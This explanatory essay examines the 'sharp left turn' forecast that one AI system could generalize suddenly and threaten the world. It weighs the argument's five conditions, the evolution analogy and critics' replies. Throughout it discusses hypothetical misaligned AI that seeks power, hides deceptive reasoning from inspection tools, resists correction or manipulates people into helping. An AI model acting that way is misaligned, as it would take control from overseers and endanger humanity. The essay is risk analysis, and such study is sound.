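# Could a single AI system become general enough to threaten the world by itself?

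## What exactly is being forecast?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system with roughly the range of a human mind, able to work on chemistry, law or engineering as needed. Several companies are trying to build it, and researchers who study its dangers disagree about what form they would take. Some expect harm from many systems at once, or from people who misuse them. Others think a single system, built by a single developer, could become capable enough to overpower humanity on its own.

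Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gave a much-discussed statement of that last view in *A central AI alignment problem* (June 2022). He called it a guess about how AI progress will go, and gave no date or probability. He wrote that some team will at some point get an AI that generalizes so well, and so far beyond its training, that it can master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, to the point where it "more-or-less singlehandedly threatens the entire world". He thought it would probably not need explicit training for its most skilled feats. He also predicted that when its abilities increase sharply, its alignment, meaning the degree to which it pursues what its developers intend, will turn out to be shallow and fail to keep up. Soares called this moment the "sharp left turn".

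According to *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the debate, Soares's post elaborated on a point from *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone that Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), also of MIRI, had posted ten days earlier. Yudkowsky argued that once capabilities generalize far at all, they generalize further than alignment does. His reason is that training corrects a system's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that happens to match the developers' wishes in every case they test and departs from them elsewhere.

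### Training, and what lies outside it

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model works through these examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. A language model's task at this stage is mostly to predict the next piece of text. In post-training, developers refine the model. They may train it further on chosen data, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. People sometimes judge the outputs, but a program can often check mathematics and computer code. Developers call rewards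 based on such checks "verifiable rewards".

A model's training distribution, D, is the range of situations and data it is trained on. Let L(w, x) be the error that a model with weights w makes on example x. Training searches for the w that gives the lowest average L over examples drawn from D. (Reinforcement learning likewise searches for the w that gives the highest average reward.) This procedure doesn't measure how the model does on situations outside D. If the model does well there anyway, it has generalized. Some generalization is routine. For example, a model trained on enough nineteenth-century English romantic poetry can produce new poems in that style. Soares has in mind an extreme form of generalization, where skill acquired in some fields carries over to others that look nothing like them.

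"Without targeted training" has at least two readings, which differ in how far outside its training distribution the system must go. The forecast is much bolder on the strict reading, where the system masters a field that had no examples at all in its training. Hardly any field qualifies, since training on a large part of the internet includes physics textbooks, papers on protein design and a good deal of psychology. On the looser reading, the training data includes text about the field, but the system has had no practice in it, meaning no graded attempts and no reward for success.

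The looser reading fits the texts better. Soares draws a comparison with humans, who reached the Moon although evolution had never selected them for rocket engineering. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter case for the same worry, defines general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics after evolving under "literally zero selection pressure" to do it. The comparison excludes selection for the field by the process that built the brain, but it allows any amount of reading and private thought afterwards, and astrophysicists do study their field for years. A machine that absorbed the bioengineering literature and worked out the rest for itself would count.

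Training a model in a field is also different from training it for a particular feat. Soares's qualification covers only the system's "most skilled feats", so the forecast would still come true if a lab trained a model on ordinary molecular biology, even with rewards, and the model went on to design something far beyond any exercise it had met. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect the dangerous feats to be of this kind. Nobody can train a system through a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology (machinery on the scale of molecules), so a system that succeeds must have learned the skill from tasks that are easier to practise. The argument is good for tasks that are slow and expensive to try, but weaker where a simulation or an automatic check makes practice easy, because a developer can then train for the task directly. Untargeted mastery is worrying partly because developers may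 not know which ability to test for, whereas a developer who trains for a task does.

### The forecast as a threat model

Safety researchers use the term "threat model" for a story of how a particular risk plays out. *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, gives a stricter definition from the researcher Rohin Shah, in which a threat model should ideally explain both how AGI comes about and how it then leads to catastrophe. Later in 2022, safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, restated the sharp left turn roughly along these lines, as three claims, the first with two optional additions.

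- Claim 1: an AI system's capabilities generalize far. It performs well in many domains for which its developers did not optimize it, with no tuning for each.
- Claim 1a (optional): capabilities in the different domains all generalize at the same time.
- Claim 1b (optional): they do so in one abrupt step and not continuously.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition.
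- Claim 3: humans cannot intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system through it.

The forecast depends most on Claim 1. Nobody is going to train a system directly to disempower humanity, so a system that is good at that task must have gained the ability from training for something else. Humans already satisfy the claim, which shows that minds of this sort are possible. The forecast also requires that AI developers be likely to find such a design and build it.

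Either of the two additions could hold without the other. Abilities in physics and psychology might improve together over ten years (1a without 1b), or ability in physics alone might improve greatly in a week (1b without 1a). A bottleneck could produce both. Suppose a system improves steadily at many skills, but all of them are of limited use until it acquires one more, such as an understanding of its own place in the world. When it acquires that skill, the others all become much more effective at once.

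Claim 2 assumes that the new system gets its power from something new, or reaches a qualitatively higher level by the old means, so techniques designed for earlier systems no longer apply. Claim 3 could come true if people fail to notice the change, either because it is fast or because they are not paying attention, or if they notice it but fail to solve the alignment problem in time.

One of the DeepMind researchers later compared this list with the threat model that the group found most plausible. In that more common story, flawed feedback in training, or a goal that carries over badly to new situations, leaves a system with aims its designers did not intend, and the system seeks power because power helps with almost any aim. The researcher judged that this story needs claims 1 and 3 but not 1a or 1b, and that it does not need claim 2 at full strength. It is probably enough that current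 techniques fail on more powerful systems in some way, for instance because the tools for inspecting a model's internal workings miss deceptive reasoning. Showing that AI abilities always grow smoothly would therefore refute the most dramatic version of the forecast but not much of the worry behind it.

### Five conditions

The three claims do not quite exhaust what Soares wrote. If one system threatens the world "singlehandedly", no rival can be strong enough to stop it. And if it threatens the world at all, as opposed to knowing a great deal, it must have some way to act on matter and on people. With these two additions, and with the spread of abilities kept apart from their pace, the forecast comes to five conditions:

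1. Breadth: one system masters many scientific fields without targeted training in each.
2. Speed: the mastery arrives abruptly, or at least faster than institutions can respond.
3. Lead: no other AI system, company or state is close enough behind to contain it.
4. Physical reach: the system can turn its knowledge into power over the physical world.
5. Failure of alignment and correction: the system does not pursue what its developers intend, and people cannot put that right in time.

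The forecast requires a system with broad abilities but does not specify how broad. Soares's three fields are examples, and a system that was superb at bioengineering and persuasion but mediocre at physics might be dangerous enough. The absence of targeted training is less essential than it seems. Soares qualified it with "probably", and a system that mastered every field through targeted training could do the same damage.

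A fast rise in an AI system's abilities would increase the risk, but a slow one could lead to the same outcome if people failed to act on what they saw. Soares clearly expects a fast rise, since in his account abilities leap and alignment fails "in the same stroke". Speed matters mostly indirectly, because an abrupt rise leaves less time for correction and makes a large lead over rivals more likely.

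A lead over rival systems is different, because this scenario requires it but catastrophe does not. Soares reports the natural objection that before a small team has an AI good enough at biotechnology to kill everyone, some larger entity, such as a state, will surely have a somewhat worse one that can still keep any single system from taking control of the future. He replies with an analogy to how humans outstripped other animals, lists some of the usual responses to it, and then declines to argue further, which leaves this condition the most thinly defended of the five in his post. Yudkowsky does not assume a long lead. He supposes that two years after the first actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. On that view, the lead has to last only as long as the first system needs to act. Yudkowsky does not find the presence of rivals very reassuring either. He expects that in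 a world of twenty superintelligences (AIs far beyond the best humans in essentially every intellectual field), the twenty would end up cooperating among themselves and leaving humanity out, which would be a different disaster from the one Soares describes.

The system would also need physical reach. *AGI Ruin* treats this almost as a corollary of breadth, arguing that a sufficiently capable mind with any reasonable channel to the outside world, such as an internet connection, will not find it hard to build up power that no longer depends on human infrastructure. Even if the system is very clever, whether it could do this is an empirical question about laboratories, supply chains and human gullibility.

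The first four conditions describe what a system could do. The fifth, that the system doesn't do what its developers want and people can't correct it, makes the system itself a threat. A system that met only the first four would be a very powerful tool, and the danger would come from whoever controlled it. The fifth condition includes correction because a misaligned system that people can notice and repair is an ordinary setback. Yudkowsky's central point here is that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive to learn from the first failure of a system able to kill everyone. He calls this the "first critical try".

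Since four of the conditions must hold together, the probability of the scenario is a product. Write B, L, R and F for breadth, lead, reach and failure:

P(scenario) = P(B) × P(L given B) × P(R given B and L) × P(F given B, L and R)

Speed has no separate factor because it acts by raising the second and fourth. If each factor were one half, a number chosen only for illustration, the product would be one sixteenth, or about 6%. But the conditions are far from independent, so estimating each in isolation and then multiplying would be a mistake. Suppose there is a compact core of general intelligence, one set of methods for forming beliefs and choosing actions that works in every field. A system that found it first might gain at once breadth, a lead and the ingenuity to act in the physical world, and the later factors would then be close to one. Much of the disagreement between Soares and his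 critics is about how strongly the conditions depend on one another.

### Neighboring dangers

Legg, Goodman and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, divide the severe risks of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The forecast belongs under misalignment, where the AI's own aims are the problem. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm and the AI helps, for example by giving a terrorist instructions for making a pathogen. The same abilities may be at work in both cases, but the remedies differ. A developer can restrict who gets access to guard against misuse, but that does nothing to correct a misaligned system's aims.

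The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar line between malicious use and malfunctions. Among the malfunctions it lists loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. That definition is wider than the forecast because it also covers a gradual loss of control, in which companies and governments hand more and more of their work to many AI systems, come to depend on them, and find that they can no longer stop or replace them. In that case, there may never be a single system that could win a fight with humanity. A thousand copies of one model that share weights and work toward the same goal, however, are most naturally counted as a single system for the purposes of Soares's forecast.

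Readers most often mistake this forecast for recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Soares wrote in a footnote that self-improvement is one way to take a sharp left turn, but that he was not talking about it. Humans outstrip the other animals even though they can neither understand nor control their own minds well enough to redesign them. In a companion piece from the same month, *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, Soares and Bensinger write that Yudkowsky's leading guess around 2003 was a "seed AI", a small and well-understood program that would take over the work of improving itself. Deep learning then showed that people could produce a good deal of intelligence without understanding it. The first AGI might therefore be so complicated and untidy inside that it could work out nanotechnology before it could work out itself. They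 still give self-improvement a decent chance of playing an important early part. It is best seen as one possible reason a single system might advance quickly and get ahead of others, so evidence against it would weaken the forecast without refuting it.

### What would change Soares's mind

A forecast with no date is open to the objection that no evidence could count against it, and Soares raised this objection himself. He said in advance that he would not be reassured by language models answering moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He expects systems to improve on many such measures before the turn comes, and he expects the improvement to create false confidence.

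Soares then named three things that could change his mind. A technical understanding of intelligence might undermine the model behind the forecast. Seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn might also undermine it, although he could not say which thresholds and only hoped to recognize them when he saw them. Full superintelligence without a sharp left turn would obviously convince him, but too late to be useful. He also conceded that people who doubt his position now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because everyone has already seen most of the advance evidence he expects.

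Soares's concession is candid, but because he never fixed the thresholds, nobody can show that any model released since 2022 has passed one. The separate conditions are easier to check. For example, experiments can measure whether training in mathematics makes a model better at biology, and the distance between the leading laboratory and the next can also be measured.

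## Why might mastery of one field bring mastery of others?

A program can beat every human at chess and be unable to do any chemistry, so a system that mastered one science wouldn't obviously master the rest. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that it would, because they think the sciences differ much less in their methods of discovery than in their facts.

Soares writes that many different training scenarios teach an AI "the same instrumental lessons" about thinking accurately and usefully. A model that learns to debug computer code needs different information from one that learns to predict chemical reactions, but both do better if they drop a guess that the evidence contradicts, keep track of what depends on what, and work back from a goal to the steps that lead there. Soares compares these lessons to arithmetic, whose few laws apply to apples and anything else one can count.

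In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training would push a system toward lessons that apply across fields. Questions about what the world is like, and how to find out, have something close to a single right answer. Training corrects faulty ways of revising beliefs as well as individual false beliefs, because both spoil a model's predictions, and a better way of revising beliefs helps with every subject.

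Training might favor general methods of reasoning because they lower the error on many tasks at once. Suppose training covers N tasks equally often. A trick that lowers the error on one task by d lowers the average error by d/N. A general method that lowers the error on every task by d/10 lowers the average by d/10. With a thousand tasks, that is a hundred times the improvement from the trick. But this calculation leaves out how hard each is to find, and training may find a thousand easy tricks before it finds one difficult general method.

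Soares thinks an AI system will eventually find its way to good general thinking, which he calls an "attractor well", something like a hollow that a ball rolls into from many starting points. A system needn't get far into the well to do impressive things, since humans are much more capable than chimpanzees and still reason rather badly by absolute standards. Yudkowsky holds that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why general intelligence exists at all, rather than just many unrelated solutions to separate problems.

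What would the core contain? The DeepMind researchers who restated the forecast as three claims speculate that it amounts to "doing things for reasons". The textbook version has two parts. The first is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing evidence e:

P(h given e) = P(e given h) × P(h) / P(e)

The second is a rule for choosing. Among the available actions, take the action a with the highest expected value, where U(o) is how much the system values outcome o:

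value of a = sum over all outcomes o of P(o given a) × U(o)

Neither formula contains anything specific to physics or psychology, which is much of the idea's appeal. But nobody can list every hypothesis about a living cell or add up every consequence of an action, so a real system has to take shortcuts. The core therefore matters in practice mainly if good shortcuts are much the same in every field. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea by saying that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, because any method that works for one works for the other. His example is convincing because color has nothing to do with driving, but it is weaker evidence that one system could master both molecular biology and persuasion, which differ in much more than color.

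The DeepMind researchers also credit Yudkowsky with the claim that gains in different domains are highly correlated. The passage they cite makes a slightly different point, that fast gains may break many safeguards at once. Still, if the core is real, gains should be correlated, because improving a shared method improves everything that uses it.

### Shared machinery, separate knowledge

Rob Bensinger, Soares's coauthor, argues that the shortcuts, the system's rules of thumb for choosing what to think about, must be very general because scientific problems vary so much. The physical world is too complicated to simulate in full, so a system that reasons about it must choose a level of detail and spend nearly all its effort on the tiny fraction of questions that matter. The rules of thumb in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, could be peculiar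 to Go because the program considers only sequences of board positions.

Bensinger suspects that a specialized system could in principle match smart humans across a whole hard science, or perform open-heart surgery in an ordinary operating room, without the basic machinery for the other sciences. But he expects people to build general reasoners first, because general intelligence evolved so early in the history of human technology. He is predicting which design is easier to find, and a specialized system that did all the work of one science would be strong evidence against his prediction.

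The machinery also doesn't come with knowledge of each field. A general system might fail at physics because it never learned any, as many clever people do. Mastery of one field would therefore make the next one quicker to learn, but the system would still have to learn it. Language models are unusual because pre-training gives them much of the written knowledge of every science, whatever the quality of their machinery. Bensinger also expects one mind that knows all the sciences to be worth more than a group of minds that each know one, because an insight in one field can lead to dozens in others.

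### One learning algorithm in the brain

Steven Byrnes, who studies how a brain-like AI might work and how to make it safe, thinks we already know from biology that one method can be enough to master many fields. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he describes the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as more or less a uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers of neurons. For readers who reject this picture, Byrnes points out that the design of the whole brain has to fit in the human genome, which is rather small, and that people with this one design, unmodified, invented farming, science, computers and rockets.

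Byrnes goes further than most people who expect AGI, because he thinks neither people nor other AIs will need to adapt it to each new use, such as some branch of industrial design. Economists tend to assume that people will have to do this work, while researchers who expect language models to become AGI tend to assume that other AIs will do it. Byrnes compares AGI to humans, who are eight billion copies of basically one brain design. A person who wants to do industrial design can work out how, and a person who sits down at the controls of an unfamiliar remote-operated robot gets much better within a few hours, without a research project or a redesigned brain. On this view, general intelligence is more the ability to figure out what one doesn't yet know than a stock of skills. An AI with this ability that had never encountered cryptocurrency in training would, on the same view, read about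 it and experiment for a day, and end up understanding it better than any expert.

The cortex is good evidence that a compact and very general learning algorithm can exist, but much weaker evidence that today's training methods will find it. Byrnes himself doesn't believe they will. He thinks language models lack the core of intelligence and will never reach superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually discover a different kind of AI that has that core. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, several researchers have left leading AI companies because they similarly believe that evolution gave human minds some basic ingredient of intelligence that training on text can't recreate.

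Byrnes thinks the ingredient could still be undiscovered despite the money at stake, though he concedes that profitable ideas rarely go undiscovered for long. People took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and researchers were confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. He also points out that nobody knows how the cortex works, and that dozens of theories about its layers disagree. That leaves room for a discovery, but it also means nobody can say how far off one is.

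The analogy with the brain also doesn't show that a single system could have all the expertise Soares forecasts. One brain design has produced both physicists and psychologists, but hardly anyone who is first-rate at both, because life is short and expertise takes years. Byrnes answers that software doesn't share these limits, because developers could run it faster, give it more artificial neurons, or make copies that study different subjects and then merge what they learned.

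### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes writes that to figure things out, a mind or a community has to generate ideas, select the good ones, and accumulate them so that each round builds on the last. Natural selection does the same with mutations.

Byrnes's main example is mathematics. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens would come out knowing more mathematics, although they had received no new data. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, also got better at chess the longer it trained, but it practiced on a simulator that recognized checkmate, so it got perfect feedback on every game. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can give an AI similar feedback in mathematics. Human mathematicians built their whole subject without such a program. They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether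 an idea is plausible and fits with other ideas, which improves with practice even without outside confirmation. Alexander Grothendieck felt clumsy beside quicker colleagues, but his discernment was so good that he rebuilt the foundations of a large part of mathematics almost alone.

This matters for breadth because perfect judges are rare. They exist for chess, formal proofs and many programming problems, but not for law, military strategy or running a business. The AI researcher Quintin Pope, whom Byrnes quotes, argues that a system can teach itself a field only if it is better at recognizing good work in that field than at producing it. Such a system can generate many attempts, score them, and train on the best. A system that depended on outside judges would become superb in the fields that have them but might stall in the rest. A system with discernment could keep improving in any field,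 which is what the forecast requires.

Byrnes considers a cynical reply, that humans don't really have discernment either. On this view, the fields without quick tests, such as moral philosophy and economics, are exactly those that have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. He sees some truth in this but thinks it is far too strong, since most intellectual progress mixes discernment with outside evidence, and some scientists learn far more than others from the same amount of measurement. If the cynic is even half right, though, an AI would tend to master what people can test before what they can't. It would then probably master psychology, one of the three fields that Soares names, later than much of bioengineering.

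In January 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models could generate ideas but could not select among them in a way that built up lasting progress. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, whereas a model kept the correction only until the conversation ended. He also noted that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. AI systems have since proved several, but programs can check proofs, so these successes don't settle how good the systems' judgment is on work that programs can't check.

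### Learning that outruns training

Accumulation requires a system to learn in some way other than the slow adjustment of its weights in training. The DeepMind researchers compare this to human culture, which changes much faster than genes evolve. They list several ways an AI could learn like this.

- The system searches internally. It tries out candidate solutions and discards the bad ones, reasons about how to think better, or hands parts of a problem to helpers that it sets up itself.
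- It keeps notes. It might write documents for itself, or look for the prompts that get the best work out of it. Its knowledge could then grow until it reached some critical point. Developers who tried to limit its memory might fail, because what the system writes can return to it later as input.
- Training finds a general method of learning, which replaces a collection of rules of thumb for separate fields and greatly speeds up learning.
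- The system reasons for longer, or more efficiently. Some input, such as an explanation of how to reason step by step in a certain field, lets it do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power that used to yield a day's.

Language models already write out long chains of reasoning and keep notes, but it is doubtful whether such methods can teach a model something really new. When a chatbot recalls a user's name or reads a file, it looks up information and its weights stay the same. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes this from continual learning, which changes the weights. Notes can give a model facts it lacks. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post that proposes training models to write better notes, treats it as a separate question whether this would also make them more intelligent.

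Byrnes thinks a language model's mastery of some fields would not bring mastery of a new one. In the discussion under his March 2026 post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he proposed a test of this. A language model would be trained on data with all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed. It would then be given linear algebra textbooks to read and asked questions that go beyond them. He predicts that it would fail. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and for each piece, information passes through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Byrnes argues that a series of new concepts that build on each other like this takes more successive steps than the layers provide. He thinks notes wouldn't help, because the model's weights stay the same and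 it has to make sense of the notes from scratch each time, whereas the connections in a human student's brain would change throughout her studies.

Several people in the discussion disagreed. One replied that written reasoning gets around the limit, because a model can write down what its last layers work out and its first layers can then read it. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations that suit its own way of reading. This critic agreed that the models of the time would fail the test, but thought later ones trained the same way might pass. The critic also doubted that an AI doing AI research would need to invent anything as deep as linear algebra, since it already knows so much from pre-training. Another participant pointed to work by the AI company Sakana, which trains one network to turn a document directly into a small change in a language model's weights.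 Byrnes replied that this isn't continual learning in the full sense he means. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes a more optimistic view from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who sees some evidence that continual learning is "not as difficult as it seems".

Nobody had run the test when Byrnes proposed it. It would be expensive, but we would learn more from it than from further argument. If a model passed, much of learning could happen through reading and writing, and a frozen model might teach itself new sciences. If it failed, that would suggest that language models are broad mostly because the text they trained on is broad.

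### Objections to the idea of general ability

Some critics accept that AI may surpass humans in every field, but doubt that a single system must have all those abilities. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes thinking of AI as a set of services, such as translation, image recognition or engineering design. Developing a new service is itself a service, made up of tasks like interpreting a request, building a system and testing it, which AI can automate one by one. Once it has automated them all, customers can have any ability they ask for. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), a set of Drexler's slides, says that automated service development "is general intelligence", but this generality belongs to the industry as a whole, so each product can stay narrow.

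Drexler also distinguishes a system's ability to learn from the skills it has learned. A perfectly general learning algorithm would "enable but not entail" any particular skill, because time, data and computing power are always limited. Broad knowledge also doesn't have to come with broad goals. A translation system might benefit from knowing psychology, chemistry and history, and still use that knowledge only to translate.

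This shows that broad ability doesn't logically require a single broad system, but developers have reasons to build one anyway. Someone who wants an AI to earn money by whatever means work, with little supervision, wants an agent rather than a catalogue of services. Also, if the service that develops new services can work out how to do any task a customer names, it has much of the general ability that Byrnes describes, unless it is itself a patchwork of narrow tools. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* (2023), Drexler judged that the theory fitted reality "quite well", although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. That difference matters here because companies now sell a single model that translates, writes software and answers questions about chemistry.

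Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival, and feel general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess by human standards, but programs that aren't especially hard to write play far better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

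They are probably right about that, but the forecast concerns physics, bioengineering and psychology, all of which humans have managed to learn. The same reply applies to their appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Most possible problems have no pattern, but the real world is orderly, and Yudkowsky ties the core of intelligence to environments with a lot of structure.

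Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger practical argument, which is that training one model on many tasks can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for limited capacity or require conflicting changes to the weights. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made its advance by concentrating on that one problem. They expect a specialist to keep beating a model that has to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry, unless the generalist has specialized parts inside it. But a generalist with specialized parts is still one system, and so is a generalist that calls on AlphaFold as a tool. They also want the field to aim for an AI that can quickly adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. Such an AI would meet the breadth condition almost by definition, even if no one called it general.

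Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many kinds of goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to weigh them against one another, so equally reasonable formulas could give the same system very different scores. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, worse than people at others, and liable even in its best fields to mistakes that few humans would make. A high score on an IQ test is therefore weak evidence of an AI's other abilities, even if it predicts other abilities in humans. A ridiculous blunder is equally weak evidence that an AI lacks other abilities, just as being fooled by an optical illusion doesn't show that a person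 is stupid.

Soares's argument doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, only a system that is good enough at a few dangerous things. But the objection does weaken the inference that a system that excels in one field will excel in others, because abilities that go together in humans may not go together in AI. Uneven abilities could also give people some protection, since a plan that requires five skills fails if the system lacks one of them, unless it can hire someone who has that skill or trick them into helping.

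Part of this disagreement is about what "general" means, which no experiment will settle, but the rest can be tested. If skill in different fields has a common core, training a model in one field should improve its performance in distant fields, and the improvement should be larger for more capable models. If Drexler or Goldfeder and colleagues are right, training should mostly help in closely related fields, and specialist models should keep outperforming generalists that cost as much to build. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view suggests that models' abilities will stay uneven across tasks even as the models improve.

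## Does human evolution show that such a jump can happen?

Soares calls humans the only real example of intelligence being developed. Natural selection shaped our ancestors' brains for life on the African savannah, and those brains later got people to the Moon. In the analogy with AI, natural selection stands for the training algorithm, the savannah for the training distribution, and rocketry for a field the system never practiced.

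Soares also says that a plot of the abilities of Earth's animals over time would show a sharp kink when humans arrived. With machines, we far outperform other animals at airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. He uses this to argue against people who expect rivals to keep any one AI system in check, since no other species was close enough behind ours to contain it.

Our brains clearly do things nothing selected them for. The claim about pace needs more care, because people had roughly modern brains 100,000 years ago and first flew less than 250 years ago. The arrival of our species can't have changed the trend in airspeed without something else that came much later. Soares expects critics to say that this later factor was culture, and that nothing already embedded in our culture can beat us in the same way. He also expects them to say that natural selection is an unintelligent optimizer, or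 that humans weren't so far above the evolutionary trend.

### Learning lost at death

Pope (2023) gives the most detailed version of the culture objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. On Pope's account, everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. Only its genes reach the next generation, and selection changes the mix of genes very slowly. Humans got around this by teaching their children, who could start from what their parents knew.

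Pope estimates how much difference this made. Suppose a brain makes two small updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one person's brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. If culture keeps a fraction f of what people learn, then:

speed of culture relative to genes = 1.2 billion × f

With f at one part in 10,000, this comes to 120,000, which Pope rounds to about 100,000 times faster. The inputs are guesses that he considers conservative. He also counts one brain update as equal to one round of selection, though he thinks the brain update is probably worth more. Even if the result were a hundred times too high, culture would still be about 1,000 times faster.

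On this account, human brains improved smoothly as they grew larger and more efficient. The improvement made little difference until learning could build up across generations, which put to use an enormous capacity for learning that had been wasted.

Pope argues that AI developers don't waste learning in this way. To copy evolution, they would have to start millions of models from scratch, train each for billions of steps, delete them all, and make one small change to the design. In practice, they use most of their computing power for a single large training run. OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computing power as the final run.

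Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which throws away the computation spent on earlier ones. But each leading model uses several times as much computing power as the one before. If the multiple were ten, all the earlier models together would have used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11% of what the new one uses. Recovering all of that would help a little, but it wouldn't increase the computation behind the new model a billionfold.

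Pope also thinks humans became so versatile because science kept widening what they could learn from, not because of a small change to the brain. If he is right, human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI to become versatile suddenly, unless its training data also becomes broader. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a problem other carmakers can avoid by not using landmines.

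### Does an explained jump still count as evidence?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that an event can still be evidence after someone has explained it. He imagines that civilization had developed steadily over millions of years. People who knew that history would surely think a sudden jump in AI less likely, so he concludes that our actual history must make it more likely. As for the clowns, he thinks if a leading carmaker really did fit landmines to its cars, we would learn something about how far to trust carmakers.

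Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. Let G be the hypothesis that powerful learning processes have a general tendency to produce sudden jumps, and let J be the human jump. The strength of the evidence is the ratio

P(J given G) / P(J given not G)

If the bottleneck was enough to cause the jump, J was bound to happen whether or not G is true. Both probabilities are then close to one, and so is their ratio, so J is almost no evidence about G. But the bottleneck explanation is uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that it has an 80% chance of being right, and that if it is wrong, a jump was certain if G is true and had a 10% chance if G is false. The ratio is then 1 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 1.2. Someone who had given G a 30% chance should raise that to about 34%.

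Mowshowitz is therefore right that "no evidence" is too strong, but the evidence is weak if Pope's explanation is probably correct.

Pope allows that AI could still advance very fast if AI systems speed up AI research or gather their own training data, for example by running biological experiments much faster than human scientists do. Mowshowitz also argues, without relying on probabilities, that both look a lot like humans working out how to teach other humans, which is the mechanism Pope thinks caused our jump. Pope sees some resemblance too, but expects smaller gains, because neither process would suddenly release a learner many thousands of times faster than anything before it.

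Mowshowitz asks why the ratio has to be so large, when a learner that is merely better than the process that built it could be dangerous. That is a fair point, but Pope was listing the conditions for AI to repeat the human jump for the same reasons. If AI jumps for different reasons, the size of the human jump is a poor guide to the size of AI's.

### Culture in other animals

Another problem for the bottleneck explanation is that other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Many learn by watching their parents. Some inherit surroundings that earlier generations altered, as beavers do with dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform the same action. Some of Pope's critics take this as a sign that monkeys could already learn a lot by imitation. If so, it is odd that no species before humans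 evolved to exploit the large benefits of passing on knowledge.

Pope's formula makes the problem worse. Culture keeps pace with genes when f, the fraction of knowledge passed on, is about one in a billion, and is 120 times faster when f is one in ten million. A young chimpanzee that learns from its mother how to crack nuts may well keep one ten-millionth of what she knows, yet chimpanzees have not made rapid technological progress.

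Pope's supporters could reply that animal traditions rarely improve. Young beavers get shelter from a dam but don't learn from it how to build a better one, and an animal can imitate an action without understanding why it works. This defense is reasonable, but it changes the explanation, because the human jump would then have required knowledge that builds on itself as well as a way to pass it on.

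In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes argues that Pope explains how ideas spread but leaves out how people select the good ones and build on them. The omission matters for AI because language models already absorb human writing on a huge scale. If humans succeeded only because ideas spread among them, AI has already had its jump, but if they also needed to select good ideas and build on them, an AI that gained those abilities could still have a jump ahead of it.

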